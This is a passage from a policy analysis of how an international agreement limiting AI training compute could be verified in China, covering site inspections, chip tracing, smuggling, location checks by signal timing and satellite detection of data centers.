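| Analog sensors | Meters show how hard the chips worked, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Measurements leave a margin of error | More places to install meters |
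| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Staff may be loyal to the violator | More people who might talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declared work | Staff may lie convincingly | More people to question |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without permission | Other states can't easily check the findings | More places to watch |

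In partial re-running, which accompanies the sensors, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks stretches of the run at random, repeats the training on the declared data from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next copy. If 10 percent of the stretches are fake, 30 checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about a month. A single cluster could do this for many sites, so the computing needed depends on the amount of training rather than the number of sites. But a cheat may be able to fabricate saved copies that pass the comparison, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

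Re-running can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done something else. To check for this, the verifier uses sensors to measure the energy the chips consume, multiplies it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, and compares the total with the declared work. The conversion rate varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's design, so the result is always approximate.

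*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by the University of Oxford, makes the most ambitious proposal for protecting secrets, a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. While a declared site works, its equipment turns the data, code and settings into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that the two match. The site's operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral center, which checks them against the strings, runs the verifier's secret tests and releases only the results, so neither government can read the data.

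One neutral center could serve every site in both countries. But Harack and colleagues assume that both sides will inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously, so each extra hall still adds work.

They estimate that devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused effort, and that verification of data center computing could work within a few years. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. In their summary table, they rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. It is hard to know whether this is optimistic, because no government has made that effort.

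Scher and colleagues therefore include cruder methods for the meantime. Under their draft, chips that inspectors can't monitor adequately must stay switched off. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so a center with slow cables could serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. This would suit a small provincial center that mostly runs models, and inspectors can check cables far more easily than they can check what the chips are computing.

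### How the threshold sets the number of sites

Whether scattered chips make inspection harder depends mainly on the agreement's threshold. If it covers only runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, inspectors would start with sites of about 33,000 H100e or more. China's three largest known sites probably all qualify, and the big technology companies may have others. Even if China put all of its 2.2 million H100e into sites just above that cutoff, it would have at most 66 of them. The United States already has about 28 sites three times that size.

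The limits in MIRI's draft are far lower:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two servers, so a university lab with a third server would have to declare it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

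The average Chinese computing center, with 3,000 H100e, would take years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only 11 days to complete one of 10²⁴. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could ignore most of China's 500 centers unless several could train a model together. Under MIRI's limits, they would have to monitor all of them, along with an unknown number of company server rooms and laboratories.

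The draft deals with scattered chips partly by barring a state from keeping them in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The technical body can order a state to consolidate its chips. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to larger, secured facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. This is technically no harder than renting cloud computing, but it would be politically difficult because it would mean asking Chinese cities to give up computing centers that they borrowed money to build.

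The timetable is also doubtful. The draft's main text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest. The draft puts clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect this to cover most chips quickly because they assume, from worldwide data on AI supercomputers, that a few facilities hold the vast majority. China's three largest known sites hold only about 16 percent of the country's compute, so the early stages could cover a smaller share of chips there.

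A high threshold may soon need to be lowered. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, an agreement that set its limit at 33,000 H100e would have to lower it to about 1,200 after three years to keep preventing the training of models with the same abilities. The average Chinese center would then be large enough to matter. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better training methods to prevent this, but such a restriction would be harder to verify than a chip count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes checks on declared chips to help verify such restrictions but concedes that they can't rule out research and training in secret data centers.

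### Which sites to visit

An agreement may not pay for permanent inspectors, in which case the two sides would have to choose which sites to visit. Suppose a state has N declared sites, d of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n at random. The chance of visiting at least one violator is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an honest site.

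If inspectors visit 15 of 150 sites at random, they have a 10 percent chance of reaching the only violator. If five sites are cheating, they have about a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one. With only 20 sites, the same 15 visits would reach the only violator 75 percent of the time. Spreading chips across more sites therefore helps a cheat if inspectors choose at random and can't make more visits. They would need 67 visits to have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of five violators among 150 sites.

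These figures assume that a visit to a guilty site always exposes it. If inspectors notice a violation only half the time, the 10 percent falls to 5 and the 41 percent to about 23. But four random rounds a year would raise the chance of reaching a single persistent violator from 10 to 34 percent.

Inspectors can do much better by considering site size. Suppose ten of the 150 sites are large enough to do a forbidden run alone. Inspectors could visit all ten and choose the other five at random from the remaining 140.

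| How inspectors use 15 visits | One large site cheats | Five small sites cheat |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 at random | 10% | 41% |
| Ten largest sites, then five at random | 100% | 17% |

Visiting the largest sites first makes it almost impossible to cheat at one of them, but leaves more room to cheat at small sites. That is a good trade unless five small sites can train a forbidden model together, so the mix of visits should depend on how well training works across several sites. For planning purposes, Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that split training loses little efficiency and that verification must include small data centers.

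MIRI's draft also allows up to 20 "challenge" inspections a year in each country, at sites with credible evidence of a violation. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat it as a violation in itself.

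### Mixed chips, idle chips and shared buildings

Each chip design in China's mix adds work for verifiers. To re-run a company's work, a verifier ideally uses the same kind of chip, but a chip made by the inspected country may have a hidden flaw that falsifies the result. Baker and colleagues suggest having the company convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, or predicting the chip's behavior from physical measurements. One expert they interviewed said that emulating a chip in software could be 10,000 times as expensive as using it. Verifiers also need to calibrate the conversion from power use to computing work separately for each design.

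Once a verifier has learned to test an Ascend 910C, it can use the same method at every site that has one. Rare designs may not matter under a high threshold. The Chinese designer Biren had shipped about 12,000 chips, too few for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days even if one cheater collected them all. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100 equivalents, however, inspectors would need a way to test every design.

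Idle chips, which many Chinese centers have, are the easiest to check. An inspector can disconnect and seal them, then check that the meter shows no power use. An owner with few customers loses little by agreeing, but could break the seals and restart the chips if the agreement collapsed.

Shared buildings are harder to inspect because a city-owned center may rent its chips to hundreds of firms, each with its own software and secrets. Some of the work may not be AI, and Baker and colleagues suggest moving that work to ordinary processors or having the verifier examine its code. Military or intelligence users would object to inspection more strongly than firms would. At sensitive sites, MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive equipment.

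The definition of a cluster also matters when tenants share a building. MIRI's draft counts all the chips in the same place as one cluster, so ten tenants with one eight-chip H100 server each would together exceed its limit. Baker and colleagues instead group chips by the entity that controls them, wherever the chips are. That works for a company like ByteDance, but it is unclear how it applies to city-owned centers. Hundreds of them would form one enormous cluster if ownership by the Chinese state counted as control, but most would be too small for the rules to cover if each city counted separately.

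### A few huge sites or many small ones

Counting chips takes about the same time wherever they are, but scattered sites add travel. At ten seconds per serial number, one inspector would need about 1,500 eight-hour days to check 4.4 million chips. Visiting 500 centers at two travel days each would add another 1,000 days, or about two-thirds more work, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

The same percentage error in measurement can hide more computing power at a large site than at a small one. If power meters have a 5 percent margin of error, up to 56,000 H100e of undeclared work could go unnoticed at Colossus 2, which has 1,112,000 H100e. That is more than enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. At an average Chinese center, the same margin would hide 150 H100e. A cheater could use the margin at hundreds of small centers at once, but would have to link them and involve staff at all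 of them, whereas hidden chips at a huge site already share a fast network. Verifiers would need more precise instruments at huge sites, possibly a sensor for every chip, while a meter on each rack might be enough in a small hall.

Large sites also hold more secrets. The leading companies train their newest models there, and inspectors who stayed for weeks would have more chances to learn those secrets. A foreign inspector would learn little of value at a provincial center that rents chips to local manufacturers. A government might therefore accept visits to dozens of small halls more readily than a permanent foreign presence at its largest campus. A high threshold would focus inspections on the largest campuses. The United States has far more of these than China, so it would have to admit more inspectors to its most sensitive sites.

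## Tracing chips from factory to data center

Inspecting declared sites can't reveal chips that a state never declared. To find those, a verifier could record AI chips as they leave the factory and track them to the buildings where they run. If the factory total exceeds the declared total, some chips are unaccounted for.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracing chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because small sites are hard to spot. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and several such sites might train a model together. A search would also waste effort, because more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than AI, and some of the buildings run classified government networks. Chip production,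 by contrast, is concentrated, with fewer than 20 plants making the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor buildings, and they think a search could work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

The first two arguments apply well to China. Chinese regulators classify data centers below 7.5 MW as small, which would include a 6 MW site, and the country has far more ordinary data centers than AI centers. The argument about production applies less well. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but SMIC, which makes Huawei's newest chips, is Chinese, so inspectors would need Beijing's permission to start tracing those chips at the factory.

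Scher and Thiergart also expect that tracking the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, could prevent secret chip production for years. SMIC does not use those machines, but according to Epoch AI, it gets close to their results by printing each layer in several passes on older equipment. This equipment also makes chips for phones and cars, so a secret AI production line would be easier to disguise.

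### Four routes to Chinese users

The 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China arrived by four routes, and each route leaves different records.

| Route | H100e | Where someone could count | Who has the records | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Chip plant, Nvidia's or AMD's sales, customs, server maker, tender | Foreign firms up to the border, then Chinese firms | Resale inside China |
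| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Chip plant, Nvidia's sales | Foreign firms up to the first buyer | Resale outside China |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | Chip plant, memory plant, packaging, designer's sales, tender | Mostly Chinese firms | Foreign parts at the start, resale at the end |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Designer's sales, installation, cloud contracts | Cloud companies and host governments | The identity of the user |

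For most legal imports, Nvidia knows which company bought the chips, Chinese customs knows when they entered the country, and a server maker such as Inspur knows where it delivered the servers. If the buyer is a state-owned computing center, it probably bought the chips through a public tender that lists the model and quantity. A verifier could compare these records, and a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

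This route has narrowed. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips to China, although Washington still allows such sales case by case. Nvidia's less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

Chips rented abroad are fairly easy to count because they sit in data centers in places like Malaysia, where the operator and the host government can both see them. It is hard to establish who is using them, since the operator may not know or want to say. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their customers, but no such rule is in force. China's local governments have no role in these rentals.

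### Smuggled chips

Smugglers deliberately make chips hard to trace, usually by having a legitimate buyer outside China resell them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of about 17,500 to 780,000.

Smugglers favor the most powerful chips because weaker ones aren't worth the risk. The most popular smuggled model in one quarter of 2025 was Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Inspectors at declared sites would want to notice a gap of about 33,000 H100 equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Only 13,200 B200s, or 1,650 servers, would provide that much computing power. Nvidia won't repair clusters that contain smuggled chips, which makes the chips less useful than these figures suggest, but ChinaTalk is unsure how much that matters.

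Some of the reselling starts in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found US-based companies with Chinese owners leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

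American enforcement has not closed the gap. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce Department investigators spent months on a Singaporean company they suspected of smuggling before their work suddenly stopped. Insiders also accuse the department's leaders of impeding smuggling investigations, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). If these accounts are right, the US government may know less about smuggled chips than its legal powers allow.

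### How local subsidies move the count to Chinese firms

Many local subsidies in China, such as the inland electricity discounts and Wenzhou's vouchers, favor domestic chips. When a data center switches from Nvidia to Huawei to qualify, Huawei, rather than Nvidia, holds the sales records for its new chips. The US government can demand sales data from Nvidia because it is an American company. It can't demand Huawei's data, though the Chinese government can.

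Without an agreement, this makes China's compute harder for Americans to estimate. Under an agreement that gave inspectors access to company records, it could make the count easier, because the domestic industry is concentrated. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei designed about 78 percent of the compute from Chinese chips, and Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin together designed 96 percent. The sales records of these five companies would therefore cover nearly all domestic chips, however many cities bought them.

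Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, so SMIC's production records would not have included them.

Memory shows the problem most clearly. Powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which it divides by the source of their memory:

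| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 | Would a count at Chinese memory plants help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory without the high-bandwidth design | 750,000 | Little, since similar memory has many other uses |
| Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | No |
| High-bandwidth, made in China by CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Yes |
| Foreign, smuggled more recently | 80,000 | No |

Counting high-bandwidth memory at Chinese plants would account for about a sixth of this year's chips. That share should grow, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to expand rapidly. CXMT also supplies Huawei's competitors, so a count there would include chips missing from Huawei's records. Epoch AI expects those competitors' share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory to grow from 25 percent to 35 percent by 2028. Huawei could still avoid the count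 by designing more chips that use ordinary memory.

### Whether one large source makes up for many destinations

If inspectors had full access to the factories, they could check a declaration with simple arithmetic:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

This sum is the same whether a state spreads its chips over 500 halls or puts them all on a single campus, so concentrated production makes up for scattered destinations when the question is whether chips are missing.

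Huawei's small output also gives inspectors some room for error. Its 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. A gap of 33,000 H100e would be 3.8 percent of Huawei's output but only 0.14 percent of Nvidia's, so inspectors would have to be about 26 times as precise to notice it in Nvidia's figures. But if Huawei hid 2 percent of its output each year at the 2026 rate, it would have enough chips for a forbidden run after two years.

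The best place to count chips is where workers test them after packaging. Earlier in the process, inspectors would have to count silicon wafers, each containing many dies, and guess how many of the dies worked. If SMIC reported that 40 percent of dies worked when 50 percent did, its records would show a fifth fewer chips than it made. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, that would hide about 175,000 H100e, enough for five forbidden runs.

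Estimates from outside China are too imprecise to replace this access. The difference between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for Chinese-designed chips is 16 times what a forbidden training run needs.

The arithmetic also doesn't show where missing chips are. Inspectors who found a gap of 33,000 H100e would have hundreds of scattered halls and an unknown number of other buildings to consider. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be difficult to find because they look much like other computers. An agreement could put the burden on the state by treating an unexplained gap as a violation, so inspectors would not have to find the chips themselves.

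### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Some proposals would have chips report their own location so that a verifier could follow them after they leave the factory. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

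d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometers

away. A server in Singapore that gets an answer in 2 milliseconds knows that the chip is within 200 km, which rules out China. The chip can delay its answer and seem farther away, but it can't answer sooner than light allows. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Data takes 4 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Ulanqab and back, so a server in Beijing could show only that a chip in Ulanqab is within 400 km, an area that includes parts of several provinces. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough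 to distinguish Gansu from Guangdong but not two data halls in the same city. The method also requires servers close to the chips. For chips in China, those servers would be on Chinese soil, and the verifier would have to be sure that nobody had moved them.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied a chip's key into a small device in Singapore, the device could answer for the chip while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government. They estimate that new chips with better security would take at least two years. A faster option is to seal a separate secure processor with the chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expect development to take one to two years, followed by about a year to produce the devices and fit them to existing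 chips. Fitting them would require physical access to every chip, and each side would worry that the other had built in a way to extract the keys.

A chip with no network connection can't respond to a location check. Response times can therefore confirm the location only of chips that respond, and an agreement would have to treat a missing response as a reason to inspect.

Nvidia has begun to use a weaker version commercially. On 30 November it said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines signal delays with data from the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*) and covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia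 to produce this year. The company will also send inspectors to sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), but has not said when the requirement will begin.

### American law and Chinese objections

As of 5 December 2026, no US law requires an exported AI chip to report its location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. The bill's final text is not yet public, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

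The Chip Security Act may not require timing checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, company statements, or location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could bring chips back before the auditors arrive. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

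People in the industry disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Nvidia meant it could add the feature and the association meant the feature might not work reliably. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects that built-in location checks could give hackers a new way into the chips.

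Two companion bills would change the supply of chips to be tracked. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese firms' use of such chips in data centers abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, which could slow SMIC's growth and limit the number of chips made in China.

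Beijing condemned the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already objected to tracking features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese objection has some merit, since a feature that reports to an American company gives information to Washington but not to Beijing. Such a feature also gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei, whose chips the American law would not cover.

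An agreement could address part of this objection by making tracking mutual. Both governments would examine the design, and American chips would respond to servers that China trusted. Neither government has proposed this.

### Chips already installed

Tracking from the factory covers only chips made after tracking begins. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about two years to produce as much compute as China already has within its borders. Even then, half of the compute in the country would come from chips that were not tracked from the factory.

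Owners would have to enter these older chips in a registry like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. A registry matters in China because chips can move between provinces after their first sale. If an underused center in Gansu sold its servers to a company in Guangdong, Huawei's ledger would still list them in Gansu. City-owned centers may have to report such sales to their local governments, but the only records of a private owner's sale may be a contract and an invoice.

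To build a starting inventory for China, the parties would need records that nobody has yet put together:

- sales by Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the other Chinese designers, with serial numbers and first buyers;
- owners' declarations of what they have now, including chips in storage;
- invoices or contracts for chips that changed hands;
- broken chips, which owners would have to keep until inspectors had seen them.

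If owners wrote off 2 percent of China's legal and domestic chips as broken, they would remove about 27,000 H100 equivalents from the inventory, which is most of the computing power needed for a forbidden training run.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for, because Nvidia's records would show them in another country. Their owners have little reason to come forward if doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. An amnesty for chips declared before a deadline might persuade many of them, but the US government would have to forgive the kind of smuggling it is now trying to stop. Without an amnesty, the amount of smuggled compute would remain very uncertain. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates differ by about 1.15 million H100 equivalents, or 35 times what a prohibited training run needs, and even complete records from Huawei would not narrow that gap.

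## Finding data centers that were not declared

A factory count can reveal that chips are missing, but inspectors would still have to find the building that holds them. Without the host's help, they would depend on evidence from rooftops, heat, electricity use and documents published by local governments. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the best public test of these methods. Huawei doesn't hide the campus, so it only tests whether the methods can measure a known site, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

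### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. The roofs in the South zone are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and almost all of that power turns into heat. Cottier and Bye therefore ruled out the North zone and kept four buildings in the other two zones.

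To get from cooling to power, they used a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst counts the units and estimates from their fans and floor area how much heat each can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) gives the formula:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that reaches the computers. The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The result for the four buildings was 286 MW.

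Epoch AI then worked out which buildings were running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and a moving fan shifts in between. Cars had parked outside one building. By 18 August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that the building had passed its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September, and allowed three more months for installing servers, which gives a start date in late December.

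A building can run with empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. This gave an estimate of 170 MW for the three running buildings. Satellite images cannot be used to check the 76 percent figure. If every rack were in use, the campus would have about a third more compute than estimated.

The last step was to estimate the number of chips from the power. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it was selling four months earlier. At 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, this gave about 113,000 Ascend chips, or 81,000 H100e in total. That is 7 percent of the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI then estimated for Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI has since raised its Colossus 2 estimate to 1,475,000, which brings Horinger down to 5.5 percent.

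### Where the estimate is weak

Epoch AI found that the cooling model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values Epoch could obtain, although product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in the permit. Misidentifying equipment is a bigger danger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

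The choice of chip matters even more. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the earlier estimate assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. The new one includes four kinds of chip, and the most numerous is Nvidia's H20, which needs far more power for the same compute. The difference in chips would not have been visible on the roof.

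The 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. About 33,000 H100e could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days, so even the low end puts Horinger above a threshold set at that level. But the interval is 105,000 H100e wide, enough for three such runs at once, so an inspector could not use satellite estimates to check whether a declared inventory at Horinger was complete.

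### How small a site can be

Large data centers usually have cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size has loading areas and trucks instead. In China, the substation is often inside its own building, and only the cables are visible.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that show none of these features. According to the paper, analysts probably can't find even a large data center in satellite images unless they already know roughly where to look.

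A vague hint about location can be enough to find a data center. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized Amazon's usual buildings there. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites too. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists gives, one set of images of all of China would cost about $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, and they could skip land far from any large power line. Examining all the images would be harder than getting them.

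A hidden site with less efficient chips has to be larger to provide the same computing power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, while Colossus 2, which has newer Nvidia chips, uses about 0.84. The table applies these rates to sites of different sizes.

| Site | IT power | What satellites can show |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | Buildings, cooling, signs of use |
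| 33,000 H100e on Huawei chips | 69 MW | Probably enough to identify, with a hint about location |
| 33,000 H100e on newer Nvidia chips | 28 MW | Often too little to tell it from other buildings |
| Average Chinese AI center, 3,000 H100e on Huawei chips | 6 MW | Little that is distinctive |
| 16 H100e, the limit in MIRI's draft | 0.01 to 0.03 MW | Nothing |

The smallest site that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days is at or below the lower limit of what satellites can reliably identify. China's shift to domestic chips makes hidden clusters easier to find, because a cluster of Huawei chips would need about two and a half times as much power and cooling as an equally powerful cluster of newer Nvidia chips. Clusters of smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore be the hardest to find.

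Undeclared data centers below about 10 MW are hard to find mainly because so many other buildings resemble them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no outside power signature that would distinguish a site of 1,000 H100e, which draws about 1 MW. Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges can also draw power steadily. The paper cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures are probably too low, because Everlyn and colleagues have since mapped more than 1,000 facilities in China alone, with an average capacity of about 24 MW.

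Inspectors get some warning when a state builds a data center from scratch. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing in October 2023 and the first sign that a building was running. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW in under 12 months, so a monthly review of images should catch most large projects before they open. It would not catch chips that a company moves into an existing building.

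### Heat and electricity

Thermal images could help distinguish working buildings from empty ones. Scher and Thiergart expect a busy data center to stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, since its chips run and need cooling around the clock. A factory that closes at night would cool down. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at resolutions of up to 3.5 meters, fine enough to show individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists treats its use on data centers as a subject for future research.

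Ordinary images can also sometimes show whether chillers are running. In December 2025, some of the new chillers at Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei had snow in their fan openings, according to notes in Globaia's copy of the Epoch AI data. A running chiller would have melted the snow, so the analysts concluded that those units were off. Such clues depend on the weather and the timing of the picture.

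Electricity records can expose a building that looks ordinary but uses far too much power. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends them as a complement to satellites for this reason, but collecting them requires the utility's cooperation. Chinese grid companies are state-owned, and the one that serves Horinger and Ulanqab belongs to the regional government of Inner Mongolia, so in practice a foreign inspector could get these records only with the Chinese state's consent.

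Sites that generate their own power would not show up fully in utility records. Such arrangements are becoming more common among legitimate operators, as Beijing encourages data centers to connect directly to wind and solar farms. An unusual power supply is therefore a weaker sign of wrongdoing than it used to be.

Scher and Thiergart point out that governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. These methods require a suspected location, or at least a small area to search.

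### Chips among ordinary servers

An operator could also put AI chips in a building full of ordinary servers. Suppose it replaces a fraction f of the racks with AI racks that each use ten times as much power. The building's power use, relative to before, becomes

(1 − f) + 10f = 1 + 9f.

Replacing a tenth of a data center's racks with AI servers would raise its total power use by 90 percent. The operator would need new cooling units and probably a larger grid connection, and an analyst could see both. Replacing one rack in a hundred would raise power use by only 9 percent, which the existing equipment could probably absorb. In a data center of average size on Everlyn and colleagues' map, 1 percent of the racks would hold 2.4 MW of AI servers, or about 1,100 H100e of Huawei chips. An agreement with a threshold of 33,000 H100e could exempt such a cluster unless 30 of them could work together.

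China's half-empty data centers make undeclared computing power harder to find by satellite, because satellite estimates measure what a building could hold. Many of these data centers have cooling for servers that their owners never installed, so an operator could add AI chips without visibly changing the roof. Where the spare capacity stays unused, the estimates are too high.

Some data centers are hard to recognize from outside even when full. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

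Inspectors would need records or access to learn what is inside a building. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of other specialized equipment, since a data center needs many components besides chips. A large order of liquid cooling systems for a building that supposedly stores bank records would be a reason to ask questions and, under an agreement, could justify a visit.

### What Epoch AI's map leaves out

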